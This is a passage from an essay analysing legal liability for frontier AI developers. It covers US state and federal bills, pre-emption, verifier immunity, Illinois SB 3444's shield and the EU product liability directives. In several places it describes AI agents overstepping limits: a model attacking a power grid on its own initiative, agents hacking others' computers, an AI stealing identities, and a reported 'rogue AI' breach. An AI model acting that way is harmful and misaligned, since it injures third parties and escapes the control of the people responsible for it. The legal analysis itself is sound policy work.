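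Legislatures could also tie damages to what other developers do. Ramakrishnan suggests considering extra penalties for a developer that tortiously causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented it. Directors could also be personally liable. This would push careless companies to copy careful ones without requiring officials to choose the precaution. It would not address a danger that no developer had yet learned to control.

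For liability and regulation to work together, a regulatory statute needs a savings clause, which keeps other laws in force. The FRONTIER Act's clause lets states enforce "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. Ordinary negligence law seems to qualify, though the clause doesn't mention tort or common law. The clause would not protect a state law imposing strict liability on frontier developers, because that law would target them. Such a law might survive anyway, since the bill displaces only new state obligations on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

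Even a clearly worded savings clause can fail to preserve the right to sue. The federal car-safety law said that meeting its standards did not exempt anyone from liability under common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still ruled 5–4 that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among restraints. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federal agency had deliberately let it choose among safeguards.

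A related question is whether a developer that obeys the rules should be safe from lawsuits. In an American negligence case, obeying a safety statute is normally evidence of care but does not decide the case, because a jury can find that a reasonable company would have done more.

Suppose a regulator requires the $300 million precaution in the trillion-dollar example and the developer complies, which leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. Its engineers then think of another precaution that costs $10 million and would halve the remaining risk. Society would gain $250 million in lower expected harm. A strictly liable developer and its insurer would save $27.5 million in expected damages, so the precaution would be worth taking. If compliance were a complete defence, they would save nothing, and the developer would have no financial reason to take it. Developers know more than regulators,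 so they could often find worthwhile precautions that the rules don't require.

The best argument for a defence is that a regulator may already have weighed the benefits of releasing a model. If an agency rightly decides that a model will do more good than harm, a developer that must pay for all the harm might still withhold it. Ramakrishnan raises the same objection to strict liability. But this argument supports a defence only if the agency had good information and considered the danger that later caused the harm.

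The FRONTIER Act gives a strong defence to the verifiers instead. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would win automatically. The main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a licence, although Fathom says verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. Losing a licence is a small penalty compared with the harm from a catastrophe, so verifiers would have a version of the judgment-proof problem. But few companies would want the job if a mistake could expose them to damages that no insurer would cover.

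Some states take a middle course with drugs, allowing compensation but generally barring punitive damages if the Food and Drug Administration approved the product. A similar rule would limit liability much more for AI than it does in most drug cases, because Weil relies on punitive damages to cover every risk too large to compensate. If the AI developer in his drug trial example had complied with federal safety rules, it would still owe the participants $10 million, but not the $2 billion for the catastrophe it had risked.

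## Are lawmakers extending developers' liability or limiting it?

American lawmakers have proposed both extending and limiting developers' liability. Several bills would make it easier to sue an AI developer, while one Illinois bill would stop most lawsuits after a catastrophe. Only two of the measures in the table have become law, both modest ones from California.

| Measure | Effect on a victim's claim | Latest step |
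|---|---|---|
| California's law on autonomous AI | Removes one defence | Signed October 2025 |
| Rhode Island S 358 and H 8052 | Developer pays if the AI's conduct would be a tort | Held in committee, March 2025 and March 2026 |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Treats AI as a product and creates a federal right to sue | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | Released for discussion, March 2026 |
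| Federal AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer pays for hacking it failed to guard against | Announced October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Blocks most claims over the largest harms | Sent back to the Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Lets a court consider a safety audit | Signed September 2026 |

California's law on autonomous AI stops those who develop, alter or use an AI system from escaping liability by saying it acted on its own (California Governor's Office, 2025). A victim still has to prove the rest of her case. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so victims cannot sue under them.

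### Rhode Island's rule

Weil helped design Rhode Island's S 358. The House version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes even a careful developer liable if its AI does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. The developer is liable only if neither the user nor a business that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill protects only people who were not using the model, and covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to modify.

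American law already treats employers much like this. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer has to pay even if it trained him well. The employer is liable only if someone did something wrong, but the driver's carelessness is enough.

In Weil's example, an AI agent steals people's identities to start an internet business. The victims would have to show that the thefts would be torts if a person committed them, and that the user neither intended nor could have expected them. They would not have to identify a precaution that the developer had missed.

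Some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. Under the bill, the jury must presume that the AI had whatever state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. The developer can offer evidence against this but can't argue that AI systems have no mental states.

Under the bill, the developer has a defence if its AI took as much care as the law requires of a human doing the same job. If a child runs in front of an AI-driven lorry and no careful driver could have stopped in time, the developer owes nothing. It also owes nothing if the AI only failed to do what its user hoped, as when a security program misses an intrusion that a competent analyst would also have missed.

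The widow in the power-grid example could not use this rule, because the criminal who used the model intended the attack. She could use it if the model had attacked the grid on its own initiative. But the developer could then argue that the user should have foreseen the attack, and that argument gets stronger as more cases of agents misbehaving become public. After the reports of 2026, a business that gives an agent access to its computers would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent breaking into someone else's.

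The 2026 version, H 8052, largely fixes this. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) exempts the developer from the new rule only if the user or the intermediary intended the harm or was negligent. The bill also covers users and drops the minimum training cost. But it makes the human-standard defence absolute and applies it to every kind of claim, including ordinary negligence. Suppose a developer knows a cheap way to make its driving system ten times safer than a careful human, and leaves it out. A jury today might find that negligent, but under H 8052 the developer would win by showing that its system drove as well as a careful human.

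Committees recommended holding both bills for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). The bills would make it easier to prove a case, but they include neither the punitive damages nor the compulsory insurance that Weil proposes, so they wouldn't make anyone pay for harm beyond what a developer can afford.

### The bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, settling an open legal question. A victim could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not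 easily deny responsibility for something its model had learned by itself.

The AI LEAD Act counts financial loss as harm. In the power-grid example, the car factory could not recover its lost production under ordinary tort law. The bill might not help the factory either, because its list of who can sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not companies. But it could help a worker who lost four days' wages.

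A plaintiff who claims that a model's design was careless would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. That is a problem for the failures that worry Weil most, where nobody knows of a safer design. The plaintiff could avoid having to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness.

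The bill also addresses the judgment-proof problem in an unusual way. If the developer is insolvent, a business that used its model can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. In the trillion-dollar example, victims could sue such a business after the developer and its insurer had together paid $110 billion. This would give businesses a reason to choose safer and better-insured developers. But most businesses can't judge how safe a frontier model is, and few could pay much of the remaining $890 billion. Trout's proposal would instead make the developer the only party victims can sue.

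The bill's last recorded action is its referral to the Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2025). PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists three more senators who became cosponsors in March 2026, including Republican Marsha Blackburn.

That month Blackburn also released a nearly 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act. It would create similar claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). She had not formally introduced the bill when the law firm wrote about it.

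At a hearing on 30 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the next day, is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack. Someone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable.

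This is a fault-based rule for a single kind of harm, so it would not apply to engineered diseases. But it covers two situations that Weil's scheme handles badly. A developer could not protect itself by avoiding tests if it already had reason to know what they would show. And attorneys general could sue over attempted hacks in which the victim may have lost nothing, such as the alleged attempt on the University of New Mexico's library.

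The bill was still a proposal in November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm adds that one of the biggest AI providers has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause doesn't bind the widow, who never signed it, but it could stop a customer that had paid her from recovering the money from the developer. The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

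Two proposals followed on 7 October. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat released a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal is mainly about safety standards, testing and audits, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Any federal bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

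### The Illinois shield

Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines a critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

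To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its test results. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify instead by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill lists the subjects the protocol must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for the model.

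Suppose a developer publishes and follows a weak protocol and carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon. Suppose also that a court finds the developer negligent but not reckless. The table values each death at $10 million and assumes that the developer and its insurer can pay $110 billion.

| Deaths | Harm | Victims could collect without the shield | Victims could collect under SB 3444 |
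|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 99 | $990 million | $990 million | $990 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $110 billion | $0 |

The hundredth death would save the developer $990 million, so the bill would penalise some precautions. A developer that paid beforehand for a way to stop such an attack after 50 deaths instead of 100,000 would make itself liable for $500 million.

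Liability already deters weakly at this scale, and SB 3444 would remove most of the deterrence that remains. If the $1 trillion attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the developer and its insurer expect to pay $110 million under a negligence rule. A $50 million precaution would then be worth taking if courts would count it as reasonable care. Under the bill's liability shield, the precaution would save them nothing unless a court might find it reckless to omit it.

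The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same threshold to make developers strictly liable. The institute reasons that the public most needs protection from the largest harms. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans and pay for annual audits, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes. That weakens the case for giving developers a liability shield in exchange for something valuable, such as published safety plans.

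SB 3444 never got out of committee. It missed its last deadline on 22 May 2026 and went back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Unless lawmakers revive it, it will lapse when the current legislature ends in January. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which another senator introduced in the same session, would have helped victims.

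### The shield California removed

California's SB 813 also began as a limit on developers' liability. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would choose the certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this defense civil immunity and warned that immunity discourages careful planning. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

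By May 2025, certification would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A plaintiff could rebut this presumption with evidence of carelessness, which she would need in a negligence case anyway.

The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no safe harbour. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the jury a good audit, but the plaintiff can still argue that it missed the danger. The law doesn't require audits, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

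### The patchwork argument

Kevin Frazier, who supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules, argues that without one, developers would have to comply with dozens of state laws with ambiguous liability requirements, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply those laws consistently.

Weil replies that this confuses liability with regulation. If two states require different safety tests, a developer has to do both, whereas liability doesn't impose separate requirements in each state. The basic elements of negligence are similar in every state, and strict liability gives developers the same incentive everywhere, which is to make a system safe enough to be worth the damages they may owe. He thinks officials' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because it uses the developer's expertise.

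He is right that liability rules rarely contradict one another, but S 358 is more complicated than his argument suggests, since courts would have to decide what a user could have anticipated and how careful a human would have been. His reply about expertise is also more convincing for compensatory damages than for the punitive damages he proposes, which require a jury to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

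A patchwork of state laws is a more serious problem for Weil's own scheme, because it would deter developers too little. Suppose only Rhode Island, home to about 1 in 300 Americans, adopted his punitive damages, and only its residents could claim them. If the expected compensable harm in the trillion-dollar example were spread evenly across the US population, Rhode Islanders would suffer about 1/300 of it, and Weil's formula would give them the same share of the $1 billion charge for the uninsurable risk. The developer would expect to pay about $3 million instead of $1 billion.

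If California were the only state to adopt them, the figure would be about $110 million, since about 1 in 9 Americans live there. Halving the risk would save the developer about $55 million of that, and would save it and its insurer another $55 million in ordinary damages, so the developer would still refuse to spend $300 million on the precaution. California could do better if its courts let victims from other states claim against developers based there, but the scheme needs a federal statute or many states acting together. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, which Congress could coordinate with insurance and testing requirements, but he objects to Congress displacing state law without replacing it.

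### What federal pre-emption would leave

Congress removed the ten-year moratorium that Weil and Frazier debated, but narrower versions have followed. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Grande (*Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, 2026). Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI, and that general consumer-protection, privacy and civil-rights statutes would still apply.

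An ordinary negligence suit would probably survive, as under the FRONTIER Act. S 358 is more vulnerable to pre-emption because it aims to change how developers build models. Such pre-emption would therefore leave victims with the law Weil considers inadequate and stop states from improving it.

Blackburn's draft is clearer about ordinary lawsuits. It says it does not displace generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", and most tort law is common law. The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it and let states give victims stronger protection.

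The White House has also put pressure on states without changing tort law. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considers onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An order like this can't stop the widow from suing, but it could discourage a poor state from passing a bill like S 358.

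### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022 and later withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have helped people suing for negligence under national law by letting courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a victim proved that a developer had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

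The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and states that software, including AI, is a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive.

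The directive makes a case easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused her injury, she may only need to show that this is likely. A developer also owes just as much if a criminal contributed to the harm. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

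If the attack on the power grid happened in Europe, the directive could help the widow but not the power company or the factory. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Companies cannot claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used only for business. The power company and the factory would have to sue under national law, where the AI Liability Directive might have helped them.

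The widow would still need to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer could respond that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That defence is unavailable if the defect came from an update under the developer's control. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can withhold this last defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, it protects developers from liability for failures that current science can't predict, which are the ones Weil most wants them to pay for.

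Even a victim who overcomes these defences receives only compensation. The directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and it doesn't increase an award when a small accident reveals a much larger danger. The developer in the trillion-dollar example would therefore still refuse the $300 million precaution. The directive also probably wouldn't cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where an American company was testing a model it had not yet put on the European market.
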